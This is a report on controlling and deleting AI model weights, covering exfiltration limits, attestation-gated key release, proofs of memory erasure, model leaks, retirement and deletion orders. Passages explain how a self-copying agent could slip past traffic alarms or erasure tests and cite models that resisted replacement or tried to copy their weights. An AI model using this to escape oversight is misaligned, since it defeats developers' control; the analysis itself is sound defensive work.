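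RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are practical. A strict limit suits storage and research systems much better than a popular public service, which sends out far more text. A token of text takes up about four bytes, so a service that generates 10,000 tokens a second sends out about 1.3 TB a year, more than the size of a 1 TB model. Under the 5% limit, a protected system holding that model could send only about 400 tokens a second. To reach 10,000, the developer could set up 25 separate systems, each with its own copy and its own limit, but it would then have 25 copies to erase when it withdrew the model.

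### Whether 100 GB is too conspicuous

Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who criticised Palisade's experiment, also objects that transferring such large models would expose an intruder. Futurism quotes him comparing a 100 GB transfer through a company network to walking through a china shop while swinging a ball and chain. He was describing an agent that has to send that much data each time it breaks into another machine.

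Compression only partly answers the objection. Reducing Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to four bits per weight would leave about 61 GB, half of what the agents in the experiment moved, but still a large transfer for an ordinary office computer. The agent would also have to make the compressed version before sending it, which takes time, disk space and possibly other software.

Sending the files slowly helps the agent more. At one megabit per second, the transfer uses only a ten-thousandth of a 10-gigabit connection, so an alarm for sudden bursts would probably miss it. But it would still send almost 11 GB a day, which an alarm on daily totals could catch. The agent would also have to remain unnoticed for the 11 days it needs to send 119 GB, slightly longer than the ten-day median that Air and colleagues cite for detecting an intrusion. At five megabits per second, it could finish in a little over two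 days, but it would send five times as much each day.

Where the transfer happens probably matters more than either trick. Servers in an AI data centre load models of this size all the time, so another 119 GB moving between two of them would hardly stand out. Large downloads and uploads of model files are also routine on GPU servers that customers rent for experiments. O'Reilly's comparison fits an ordinary company's network much better than either of these settings.

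But a server that only answers questions should send out little except text. Even at 10,000 tokens a second, it would need more than a month to send 119 GB of text, so a transfer of that size to an outside address in one afternoon should be obvious to anyone who measures its traffic. RAND recommends automatic alarms at SL3 for sharp rises in traffic and for large outputs that are not readable text. The objection holds where a developer gives each machine a narrow job and watches for activity outside it, but 100 GB can leave an unmonitored general-purpose machine without attracting attention.

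The objection doesn't apply to an agent that can have its new machine download the same open-weight model from a public website. No large file then leaves the original network, and the provider of the new machine sees only a customer downloading a popular model.

### Releasing keys only to approved machines

Access limits and logs work best on the developer's own systems. Some customers want to run a closed model on machines they control, where the developer has traditionally had to rely on a contract. Confidential computing offers a technical form of control.

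Whoever runs a physical machine can normally read what is in its memory. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that confidential computing uses processor features to isolate a program and encrypt its memory with a temporary key, which protects the data from the host machine. The isolated area is called a trusted execution environment. Through remote attestation, the hardware can also send a signed statement about which software is running there, which another computer can check.

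The Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE published in September 2026 as a preliminary specification, combines these techniques. The developer encrypts the weights and attaches a signed document, the manifest, that identifies them and lists the approved software. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* and the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describe what happens when a server wants to run the model:

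1. The server asks a key broker, a program that controls the decryption key, for permission. The broker replies with a random challenge that works only once.
2. The server's processor signs a statement that contains the challenge, a fingerprint of the running software and a temporary public key. If the manifest requires it, the GPU provides evidence as well.
3. The broker checks the signatures, whether anyone has revoked the certificates behind them, whether the statement is fresh, and whether the fingerprint is on the approved list.
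4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key so that only this server can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The single-use challenge prevents an attacker from replaying an old statement. If an unapproved machine passes on a statement from an approved one, the temporary public key ensures that the unapproved machine receives a key it cannot decrypt.

An agent that copied the encrypted weights to a rented server would therefore be unable to use them unless that server also passed the check. The developer would not have to find the copy to keep it from running.

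Destroying a master key does not remove the weights from the memory of running servers. The manifest also addresses this problem by requiring each approved server to renew its permission at regular intervals. A server that fails to renew must stop serving the model and erase its key, so the developer can withdraw the model by having the broker refuse all renewals. If renewal were required every 24 hours, every server that follows the rules would stop within a day. Shorter intervals would make withdrawal faster, but a short failure of the broker would then interrupt the service for everyone.

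This depends on the approved software working properly, because a fingerprint identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, writes for the Agentic AI Foundation that an approved application able to export the weights can still do so after attestation. He also warns that a program can record that it has wiped a key while the key is still in memory. Someone has to review the software for both problems before the developer approves it.

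### What the 91 tests check

OPAQUE published 91 tests with the specification, and its own reference program passes all of them. The tests cover the signatures on the manifest, the decision to release a key, the rules for a running server, and the records that link modified models to their originals. In a separate demonstration, the broker released the key when Siddique presented an approved fingerprint, then withheld it when he presented a changed one.

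These results show that the program follows the specification's rules when it receives particular inputs, but not that any hardware protects a model. Help Net Security reports that the tests use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPUs, which is a serious omission for a standard meant to protect AI models. The public demonstration runs the broker and the server as one ordinary program with a placeholder key, so it involves no protected hardware and no weights. Siddique calls the tests a self-test and "not independent certification".

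OPAQUE says it has also run the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on protected AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. That would be better evidence, but OPAQUE has an interest in the result, having announced a commercial platform for confidential computing in June (OPAQUE, 2026), three months before it released the manifest. The specification is open, though, so others can write their own versions and repeat the tests.

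Physical attack is a more fundamental weakness. The broker accepts a statement because the processor signed it with a secret key built into the hardware. An attacker who extracts that key can sign false statements on any machine, and the broker cannot distinguish them from real ones. Help Net Security notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on these chips and that OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem. In 2024, RAND called confidential computing an important next step, but RAND also required protection against physical attacks, which GPU versions lacked at the time.

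The risk of physical attack depends on who has the machine. A customer running the model in its own building can open the case and attach equipment to the chips, as can a criminal group with its own hardware, but an agent that has broken into a server over the internet cannot. The manifest is meant for models that run on customers' machines, where physical attacks are hardest to rule out.

### What a cloud provider can see

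A replica on a rented server usually runs on software its operator chose, outside any scheme for controlling and recording who can copy the weights. The cloud provider may then be the only organisation able to notice it.

The provider knows which account rented the machine, what kind of machine it is, how long it has run and who pays. It can measure how much data the machine sends and receives, which addresses it communicates with, and roughly how hard its processors are working. Providers don't routinely read customers' files or memory, and customers would object if they did. From the outside, a replica that answers requests around the clock looks like any of the thousands of legitimate services that run the same open-weight model with the same free software.

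Confidential computing lets the provider see even less of what a machine is running. The memory encryption that protects a developer's weights from a customer would also hide a rogue replica from the company that owns the machine. The provider could still switch the machine off, but it would have to base that decision on account details, network traffic or a complaint.

That makes the customer's identity important. Large providers typically ask for an email address, a phone number and a payment card. Many also limit how many GPUs a new account can rent until staff or an automated system approves a request for more. Some smaller GPU rental companies accept cryptocurrency and ask for less information. Providers may demand identity documents when a payment or account looks suspicious, but a person with a working card can often rent a server without showing any.

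These checks vary in how well they would stop an agent acting alone. Requiring a selfie and a matching identity card stopped every model in AISI's 2025 tests. An agent can much more easily confirm an email address or a text message, particularly if it already has access to somebody's inbox or phone number. Providers that require only a payment card are mostly checking that the card works.

Sign-up checks also give the provider little information about who uses the account later. A customer may hand the account to an agent, and an agent that steals the password to an established account also gets its payment history and GPU allowance. The provider would have to notice a change in the account's activity, such as a first purchase of GPUs by a customer that has only ever run a website.

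## What can be proved about a deletion

When a developer says it has deleted a model, it may mean that a particular device no longer holds the weights, that the developer has erased every copy it knows of, or that no copy exists anywhere. Only the first claim can come close to being proved mathematically.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| This device no longer holds the weights | A test showing that other data fills all its storage, or its destruction in front of witnesses | Storage that the test missed, or help from another machine |
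| The operator has erased every copy it knows of | An inventory, evidence of erasure for each entry, and records that the operator could not have altered | A missing entry or a forged record |
| No copy exists anywhere | Searches can make it more likely but cannot prove it | One surviving copy |

### Filling a device with random data

A device can't prove directly that it lacks a file, since it could leave the file out of its report. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced an indirect proof for small sensors. The device shows that it is holding enough random data to fill its memory, which leaves no room for anything else.

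The test involves a verifier, who wants the proof, and the device:

1. The verifier generates enough random data to fill all the device's writable memory and sends it.
2. The device stores the data, overwriting whatever was there.
3. The device uses the last 128 or more bits it received as a key, and computes a keyed checksum of all the rest.
4. The verifier, who has the same data, computes the same checksum and compares the two.

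If R is the random data without its last part, and K is that last part, the device returns:

proof = checksum of R under the key K

The checksum has to be a keyed one, with the key sent last, so that the device must store all the other data before it can start the calculation. With an ordinary checksum, a dishonest device could process each piece of data as it arrived and then discard it, leaving its old contents in place. The device can't save space by compressing the data, because random data has no patterns to exploit.

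Perito and Tsudik tried this on a sensor with 644 KB of memory. Sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and the fastest of three checksum methods took another 28. The proof assumes that nobody has altered the hardware, that the test covers all writable storage, that a small program in read-only memory runs the procedure, and that the device gets no outside help during the test.

The mathematics is also incomplete. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* that the 2010 argument is informal and doesn't specify what properties the checksum needs. They tested seven memory-erasure methods on three small devices, the largest with about 440 KB of memory. An 80 GB GPU has about 180,000 times as much. One method with a formal proof guarantees the erasure of only a thirty-second of the memory, which would leave up to 77.5 GB unaccounted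 for on this GPU. Another formally proven method takes time proportional to the square of the memory size, so on equally fast hardware the GPU would need more than 30 billion times as long as the largest device tested.

### The same test on an 80 GB GPU

Suppose a verifier wants proof that the four-bit version of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which takes up about 61 GB, has been deleted from an H100. The verifier can fill the GPU's memory with 80 GB of random data, which takes 64 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second, and ask for a 128-bit checksum of that data. If the GPU kept the weights, it would have room for only 19 GB of the random data and could not compute the checksum. Its chance of guessing the answer would be one in 2¹²⁸.

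But the server that holds the GPU has other places to store data. Before the test, the operator could copy the weights to a disk. The GPU would then pass legitimately, and the operator could load the weights back a minute or two later. Alternatively, the operator could leave the weights in the GPU, put 61 GB of the random data in the server's main memory, and read it from there to compute the checksum. The verifier would then wrongly conclude that the GPU no longer held the weights.

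To rule out both tricks, the verifier has to fill the main memory and the disks at the same time. A server with 64 TB of disk space would need more than 14 hours to receive that much data at 10 gigabits per second. Like ordinary overwriting, the test also can't reach the spare space on flash drives, so removing and destroying the disks may be easier.

Perito and Tsudik suggest a cheaper test, which checks only a random sample of the memory. If a fraction f of the random data is missing and the verifier checks t blocks:

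probability of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ᵗ

In the paper's example, 1% of the data is missing and the verifier checks 512 of 5,120 blocks. The formula gives a 99.4% chance of detection, although the paper prints 99.94%. Sampling works very well against someone hiding a whole model. If 61 of the 80 GB were missing, five checks would detect it 99.9% of the time.

Sampling a GPU's memory works very badly for checking that an encryption key has been deleted. A 32-byte key takes up less than a billionth of the memory, so a sample would almost certainly miss it. Even the full test could miss a key, because the test needs some working memory for its own calculation, around 260 bytes on the sensors, and a key would fit there. That would matter if an encrypted copy of the weights had survived elsewhere.

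### Help from another machine

An operator can also defeat the test by having another computer store the random data and compute the answer. Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues note in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that earlier designs ruled this out by assuming the device was cut off from everyone except the verifier, for instance by radio jamming.

Bursuc and colleagues replace this assumption with a time limit. After filling the device's memory, the verifier asks for one randomly chosen block at a time and measures how long each reply takes. A device that has the block can answer at once, but one that has to ask a distant helper replies too late. Their security proof therefore holds even if the device can communicate with the helper, as long as doing so takes longer than the limit.

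The guarantee covers most of the memory, but not all of it. Gil-Pons and colleagues give an example with 71 questions and 8 KB of memory, in which a cheating device has at most one chance in a thousand of passing. At that level of confidence, the verifier can be sure of only 90% of the memory.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a one-millisecond limit on the round trip excludes helpers more than 100 km away. This limit does not exclude a helper in the same data centre, which may be in the next rack or may be the server's own main memory, a few centimetres from the GPU.

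### Timing a GPU's memory

A GPU reads data from its own memory much faster than from the rest of the server. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested whether an outsider could use this difference to tell where data was stored. They put 60 GB of random data in the memory of an H100. At unpredictable moments, the GPU received new random numbers and had to use them in a calculation that jumped around the stored data, with each step depending on the one before. The outsider checked both the answer and how long the calculation took.

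In 550 measurements, response times differed by more than 350 milliseconds depending on whether the data was in the GPU or in the server's main memory. Replies also slowed down when Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter model on the same GPU, because the model and the random data didn't both fit and some of the data spilled into main memory.

This is useful evidence against an operator who keeps the weights in the GPU and moves the random data out. But 60 GB of random data leaves 20 GB free on an 80 GB card, so an 8-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter could remain there throughout. Moving out a small part of the random data would also be hard to notice, because moving 1% would add only about 3.5 milliseconds if the delay is proportional to the amount moved.

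Another GPU of the same type could also give the answers. Monfared and colleagues propose identifying a GPU's type by its characteristic rounding errors, but the method can't distinguish one H100 from another, and they acknowledge that an operator could pass the work to an identical GPU. This is a serious weakness in a data centre with thousands of identical GPUs, because a request to a nearby server takes far less than 350 milliseconds.

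They designed these tests to monitor how people use GPUs, not to verify deletions, and state that the results are not cryptographic proof. They also haven't set a threshold for a suspicious delay or measured how often the test would give a false alarm or miss a violation. Their other tests measure how long certain calculations take, because these slow down when a language model is running on the same GPU. These tests could suggest that a model has stopped running, but they would not detect a stored model that nobody is using.

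### From one device to every known copy

An operator with many machines can move the weights from a machine that has not yet been tested to one that has already passed. The verifier therefore has to test all the machines at once or stop data from moving between them. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* proposes filling the memory of a whole AI cluster with random numbers in minutes, but accepts that a small amount of memory may be impossible to wipe.

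The verifier also needs to know whether any weights left the cluster before the wipe. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* collects evidence by default with network taps, which copy passing traffic, and treats memory tests as an optional addition. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how such taps could work. A device on the connection computes checksums of small groups of data packets, and the verifier keeps the checksums. The verifier later picks some of them, and the operator must produce data that matches each one and show that the declared work would have generated it.

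An operator who had sent out weights disguised as ordinary answers could not find innocent text with the same checksum. But the taps have to cover every connection from the day the weights first existed, and they wouldn't detect an employee carrying the weights out on a disk. The paper also leaves the details of the checking facility for later work.

Without such outside records, the verifier depends on the operator's inventory and access logs. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of methods for checking machine unlearning, describes how a model's owner can swap entries in its training logs and pass a check without retraining. A developer with full control of its storage logs could similarly omit a copy from them.

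An inventory should also include models derived from the original. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, studied a similar problem in the notes AI agents keep about their users, where a summary may repeat a secret from a message the user later deletes. After ordinary deletion, an attacker with all the files and current keys could recover 70 of 71 secrets. When each item had its own key and the system destroyed only the deleted message's key, the attacker could still recover 67, mostly because the summaries had separate keys.

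Ameur and colleagues then made the key of each summary depend on the keys of everything the agent had read while writing it. Destroying the key of one message made every summary derived from it unreadable, and the attacker recovered nothing. A developer could protect weights the same way by making the key of each fine-tuned or compressed version depend on the key of its parent. The developer could then erase a whole family of models without listing them, but it would also lose any versions it wanted to keep. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that no storage scheme can erase what someone has already copied out of the system.

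Cryptographic proofs of computation have the same limitation. However efficient the proof, it shows only that a program ran correctly on one copy of the model, and the developer could have kept another. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) presents proofs that a server carried out an agreed unlearning procedure, tested on simple statistical models and small neural networks. Larger models require far more computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that proving a single fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, and fits on one 80 GB card only because the card processes one layer at a time.

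### Why a search cannot rule out every copy

If an inspector searches every place on a list and finds nothing, the weights may still be somewhere else. A longer list doesn't solve this, because the weights could be on a memory stick in someone's drawer. The test with random data works for a single device because its capacity is known and the verifier can fill all of it, but nobody can fill all the storage in the world.

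A search can still change how likely a hidden copy is. Let h be the probability of a hidden copy before the search, and c the probability that the search would find it if it existed. If the search finds nothing:

remaining probability = h(1 − c) ÷ (1 − hc)

If the probability that a hidden copy exists (h) is 20% before a search, and the search has a 90% chance of finding such a copy (c), an unsuccessful search reduces the probability to about 2.4%. That may be low enough for many decisions, but it depends heavily on c, which the inspector can only estimate. If someone is deliberately keeping a copy, c may be far below 90%, because they will choose a place that inspectors are unlikely to search.

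### Copies whose bytes have changed

An inspector who reaches the right disk still has to recognise the model. The inspector usually computes a checksum of each file and compares it with the original's. SHA-256, a common choice, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. It is designed to be collision-resistant, which Eisenhofer and colleagues define to mean that finding two different inputs with the same result is infeasible. A match is therefore very strong evidence that two files are identical.

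If the checksums differ, the inspector learns only that the files are not identical. Changing one bit in a 122 GB file changes about half of the checksum's 256 bits, so the new checksum is no more similar to the original's than an unrelated file's would be. Compressing a model to four bits per weight rewrites nearly the whole file, and further training can change many or all of the weights. A simple checksum search would miss even a copy that had only been split in two.

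Model fingerprinting instead measures how similar two models are. One method compares their weights position by position and calculates the correlation, which is 1 for identical weights and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve, rounding them to 16 well-chosen, evenly spaced values leaves a correlation of about 0.99 with the originals. Two models trained from independent random starting points would rarely have a correlation above 0.003 by chance in a sample of a million weights. These figures suggest that compression alone would do little to hide a copy from an inspector who can read its weights.

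An inspector who finds weights on a server needs something to compare them with, which is a problem if the developer has deleted the original. A sample of a million of the original weights would be enough. The developer could safely leave this sample with the inspector, because it can't be used to run the model. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 2 MB.

Someone can still defeat a simple comparison of weights by reordering the model's internal units in a consistent way, which moves the weights to different positions but leaves the model's answers unchanged. A reliable fingerprint has to use properties that such changes don't affect. An inspector who can only send questions to a running model can compare its answers with the original's. This evidence is weaker, because further training changes a model's answers, and a different model trained on the original's answers may resemble it without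 containing any of its weights.

All these methods require readable weights or a working replica, so they don't work on an encrypted copy on an idle disk. Declaration rules could help with copies in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes a requirement that any model in large-scale use have a declared training history. An inspector could then challenge an undeclared model without first working out where it came from.

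### Training the model again

A developer that erases every copy of a model may still be able to recreate it. Eisenhofer and colleagues describe a simple way to check how a server trained a model. The user receives all the data and the random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training) and repeats the training. A developer that keeps the same materials and its training code can do this after a deletion.

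The new weights may not be identical to the old ones. Monfared and colleagues cite research showing that different types of GPU round numbers slightly differently, and these differences can add up over a long training run. The new model would then be similar, but its files wouldn't match the old checksums. If the developer also used a new random starting point, a position-by-position comparison of the weights would probably find no connection either.

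Retraining a leading model from scratch is expensive, so deletion is still a substantial obstacle, though a much smaller one if an old checkpoint survives. A developer with a checkpoint from 95% of the way through training would have to repeat only the last 5% of the run. An order meant to stop a developer from using a model again therefore has to cover its checkpoints and, depending on the purpose, its training data and code.

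### When only one party can check

A dispute in September 2026 over customers' program code, not model weights, shows how little an outsider may be able to verify. Stan (2026), in *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded*, reports that a Chinese developer who writes as Ferstar found a 313 MB encrypted archive in the local folder of ZCode, a programming tool from the AI company Z.ai. The archive contained a commercial project of his, including its change history, and was waiting to be uploaded to Alibaba's cloud storage. ZCode had tried and failed to send it 564 times, but had successfully sent a smaller file.

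Ferstar said that neither he nor the ZCode program on his computer could open the archive, because the key was on Z.ai's servers. He also said that uploading was on by default and that there was no button to turn it off. Z.ai apologised and said it had resolved the problem, which it traced to a feature for indexing customers' code.

According to Stan's headline, only Z.ai can say whether it has deleted the uploaded code. A customer can't inspect Z.ai's storage or tell whether anyone there has used the key to make a readable copy. Trust in a statement from Z.ai would therefore depend mainly on the company's reputation and any penalty it would face for lying, which a sworn statement might increase.

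Alibaba's records could be better evidence because they come from another company. They might show that someone deleted a particular file and whether anyone downloaded it first. If Ferstar had kept an identical encrypted file, he could also give Alibaba its checksum to search for. Neither the records nor the search would reveal a decrypted copy on Z.ai's own machines.

If Ferstar had held the only key, he could have destroyed it himself, without having to rely on Z.ai to delete anything.

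## What happened when models leaked, were retired or were ordered deleted

Developers and hosting sites have often stopped offering a model, but there is no public case of anyone removing every copy after outsiders had the files. Models that never left their developer were easier to withdraw, although OpenAI took six extra days to find one checkpoint when it locked away a research model in July 2026. When a US regulator ordered companies to delete models, it accepted the companies' own statements as proof of deletion.

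### Meta's LLaMA and later leaks

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also send pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to switch off. Another person then proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth.

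At two bytes per parameter, the four models together take up about 236 GB. Meta had checked who received them, but every recipient got ordinary files that worked without Meta's help, so one careless or dishonest recipient was enough to leak them.

Meta responded with takedown requests. GitHub, for instance, removed a script by the developer Shawn Presser that downloaded the weights. This made the files a little harder to find, but the script did not contain the weights, and people could keep sharing them over BitTorrent. Meta's legal position was also uncertain, because courts had not settled whether copyright protects numbers that a training program produced.

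The leaked files soon became more useful. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that could run a compressed LLaMA on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford, who had permission to use the weights, fine-tuned the smallest model to follow instructions and called it Alpaca. They took their public demo offline within about a week, but they had already published the training data and code, so anyone with the leaked weights could make a similar model.

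Meta never regained control of the leaked LLaMA weights. In July 2023 it released a successor, Llama 2, whose weights companies could download and use commercially. Converted copies of the original LLaMA were still on Hugging Face in 2025, under accounts unconnected with Meta. By then the leak mattered less because much better models were free and few people had a reason to want the original. Takedown requests contributed little to this change.

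In another leak, in January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of one of its older models. Mistral had watermarked that version, which can help a developer identify who leaked a file but not retrieve it. Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader might credit Mistral, but he did not demand the model's removal.

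### Removals from Hugging Face

A developer can also release a model deliberately and then try to withdraw it. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft released WizardLM-2 on Hugging Face and took it down about a day later, saying it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the weights put them back online. The licence allowed this, so Microsoft could not claim infringement.

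The host can also remove a model. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a modified version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its maker, who uses the name Audnai, had removed the model's refusals and advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late* attributes the removal to a breach of Hugging Face's content policy, which prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It cites the publication Hive Security, which found no evidence connecting the decision to Nvidia, the chip maker that had agreed to buy Hugging Face.

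The removal accomplished little. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a month later Audnai still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, although users had to accept conditions before downloading the files. A different account offered a version "built for offensive cybersecurity". In July, Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. The company did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about why it had removed one model and left others.

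Stricter enforcement would still leave the original GLM-5.3 available, and it has most of the capabilities that make the modified versions dangerous. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. Free software such as Heretic removes a model's refusals, so anyone with the original and enough computing power can make a new modified version each time one is taken down.

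Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes this from offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. That distinction is the best argument for taking such models down. Doing so adds work for people who would download a ready-made model but would not make one, although it cannot take the model back from people who already have it.

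### Archives meant to outlast the host

Some users responded to Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face by urging others to save models while they could. The technology blogger Da7em predicted that the site would shut down if Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his position. According to Qazinform, Da7em recommended downloading several models, including GLM-5.3, even for people whose computers could not yet run them, and advised saving four-bit versions.

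There is little evidence for his prediction. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied, "We're not going anywhere!" Nvidia has promised that developers will still be able to upload and download models, and it profits when people buy its chips to run them. But even a false alarm can make a model harder to withdraw, because people who believe it make copies that no company has a record of.

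*LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, describes a members-only archive of the same name that distributes open-weight models over BitTorrent. New members need an invitation or have to apply. On 30 November 2026, its public catalogue had 33 entries totalling about 936 GB, which would fit on a one-terabyte disk. Of the entries, 23 were versions modified to remove refusals, and 30 belonged to the Qwen family.

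The archive had not yet preserved any model that had disappeared from its original page. On 1 December, every Hugging Face page listed as a source in its catalogue was still online, with no restrictions on access. The file sizes and checksums in the archive's records also matched the originals for every entry, according to the post. People who download from strangers can therefore check that the weights are authentic, which makes such an archive a usable replacement for the original page.

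Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers links to models that it says "can never be taken down". No single company can switch off a file that many people share over BitTorrent, but the file becomes unavailable if the last person with a complete copy stops sharing it. LibreAGI's rules reflect this problem by giving members four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy is left.

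Even so, a few committed people can preserve a file. If 20 people have a copy, and each has an independent 10% chance of still having it in five years, the chance that at least one copy survives is 88%. A popular model has far more than 20 holders, but an obscure modified version may have only one or two, so removing it from Hugging Face soon after upload could well eliminate it.

Computers that share a file over BitTorrent connect directly to one another, so an investigator who joins a public group of sharers can see their network addresses. This is harder with a members-only archive, and neither kind of archive reveals people who have downloaded a model and stopped sharing it.

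### Retired models and their stored weights

Companies that keep their weights private can end access to a model on a date they choose. OpenAI and Google publish shutdown dates for the models they sell through their APIs and recommend replacements. These notices give customers time to switch, but neither company commits in them to keeping or deleting the weights.

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of the models it has released, and of any it uses significantly inside the company from now on, for as long as the company exists. It has also promised to interview each model before retirement and keep a report with the weights. The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories.

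Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company retires models to free capacity for new ones. People who prefer a retired model have to switch, and researchers can no longer repeat or extend earlier studies that used it. Anthropic also mentions possible risks to safety and to the models' welfare, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

The safety reason is directly relevant to self-copying. In Anthropic's tests, some models acted against their developer's wishes when they faced replacement, and in experiments by Meinke and colleagues, some tried to copy their weights elsewhere. A model that expects its developer to keep its weights might have less reason to do this. That is plausible, but it assumes that the model knows about the promise, believes it and cares more about having its files preserved than about continuing to run. A model trying to finish a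 task gains little from being in storage, because it can't continue the task there.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, in January 2026, but Anthropic kept it available to paying users of its app and to API customers who asked for it. OpenAI had already reversed a retirement in August 2025, when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days after many complained. It retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

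Anthropic calls preservation "a small and low-cost first step", and storage does cost little. Ordinary cloud storage is about $23 per terabyte a month, so a developer could keep a one-terabyte model for less than $300 a year. Protecting the model costs much more, because a thief needs only one copy and the developer has to guard it indefinitely. If the chance of a successful theft were 0.5% a year, it would be about 10% over 20 years.

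A retired model should be easier to protect than one in use. Since it doesn't have to serve customers, the developer can keep a few encrypted copies on machines without a network connection and store the keys elsewhere. The strict limits on outgoing data that RAND's experts argued about would cause little inconvenience. A developer that wants to give researchers access on request loses part of this advantage.

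A stolen model is of little use to a criminal once anyone can download a better one for free. This is a good reason to keep most old models, but a weaker reason to keep one that its developer withdrew because it had an unusual and dangerous ability that free models still lack.

A promise to keep a model's weights for as long as the company exists does not cover what happens to them afterwards. If Anthropic closed or went bankrupt, the weights could be among its most valuable assets, and a buyer might have different plans for them. A developer that intends to keep dangerous weights should decide in advance who would inherit or destroy the files and keys.

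### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required several companies to delete models they built with data they should not have collected or used. According to the FTC, Everalbum used photos from its storage app, Ever, to develop face recognition software without properly telling users, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, collected data from children under 13 through a weight-loss app without the parental consent the law requires. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged many customers.

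| Company and year | What it had to delete | Deadline for the models | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Models and algorithms built with biometric data from users of the app, photos from closed accounts, and face data of users who had not consented | 90 days | A statement to the FTC, sworn under penalty of perjury |
| WW International, 2022 | Models and algorithms built with the children's data, and the data itself | 90 days | A sworn statement to the FTC |
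| Rite Aid, 2023 | Photos and videos from the face recognition system, and any models derived from them | 45 days | A written statement to the FTC. Rite Aid also had to ask other companies that had received the images to delete them and confirm it in writing |

The orders against Everalbum and WW International cover anything each company developed "in whole or in part" with the data. This definition is sensible because an order still applies after someone compresses a model or trains it further. To comply, each company has to know which data went into which model.

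The FTC relied on the threat of punishment to enforce these orders, none of which required an inspection of the company's servers or a technical test of what its devices held. Lying under oath is a crime, and when the Everalbum order became final, each violation could cost the company up to $43,792. An employee who knows about a hidden copy can also report it. These are good reasons for a company not to keep a copy deliberately, but they do not help it find one it has forgotten.

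The deadlines are also shorter than the 180 days Google Cloud can take to clear its backups, so a company could truthfully report a deletion to the FTC while its provider's backup still contained the file.

A company could delete a model and stay in business. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, said in January 2021 that its latest face recognition model did not use data from users of its Ever app. The order took away what the company had gained from those users' photos but left it free to train again on other data, so this remedy suits a case about misused data better than one about a dangerous ability.

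None of the three orders concerned a large language model. In a 2025 settlement with authors, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded, but did not have to destroy any models. A leading model costs far more to replace than Everalbum's did, so its developer would have more reason to fight a deletion order and, if it lost, to keep a copy.

### The European Commission's power to require withdrawal

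Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also ask for less drastic measures to reduce a risk. It may first discuss the problem with the provider and make the provider's commitments binding. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

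The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, and it does not appear to have required any provider to withdraw or recall a model.

The EU AI Act defines withdrawal as preventing a system in the supply chain from becoming available on the market, and recall as getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Neither definition requires the provider to delete the model's weights. Both definitions cover AI systems, the products built on models, and it is less clear what returning a model would involve.

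The provider of a closed model could comply by blocking European customers and telling its cloud partners to do the same, and the model could stay in use outside Europe. The provider of an open-weight model could do little beyond removing its own download page, although the Commission could ask European companies that build on the model to cooperate.

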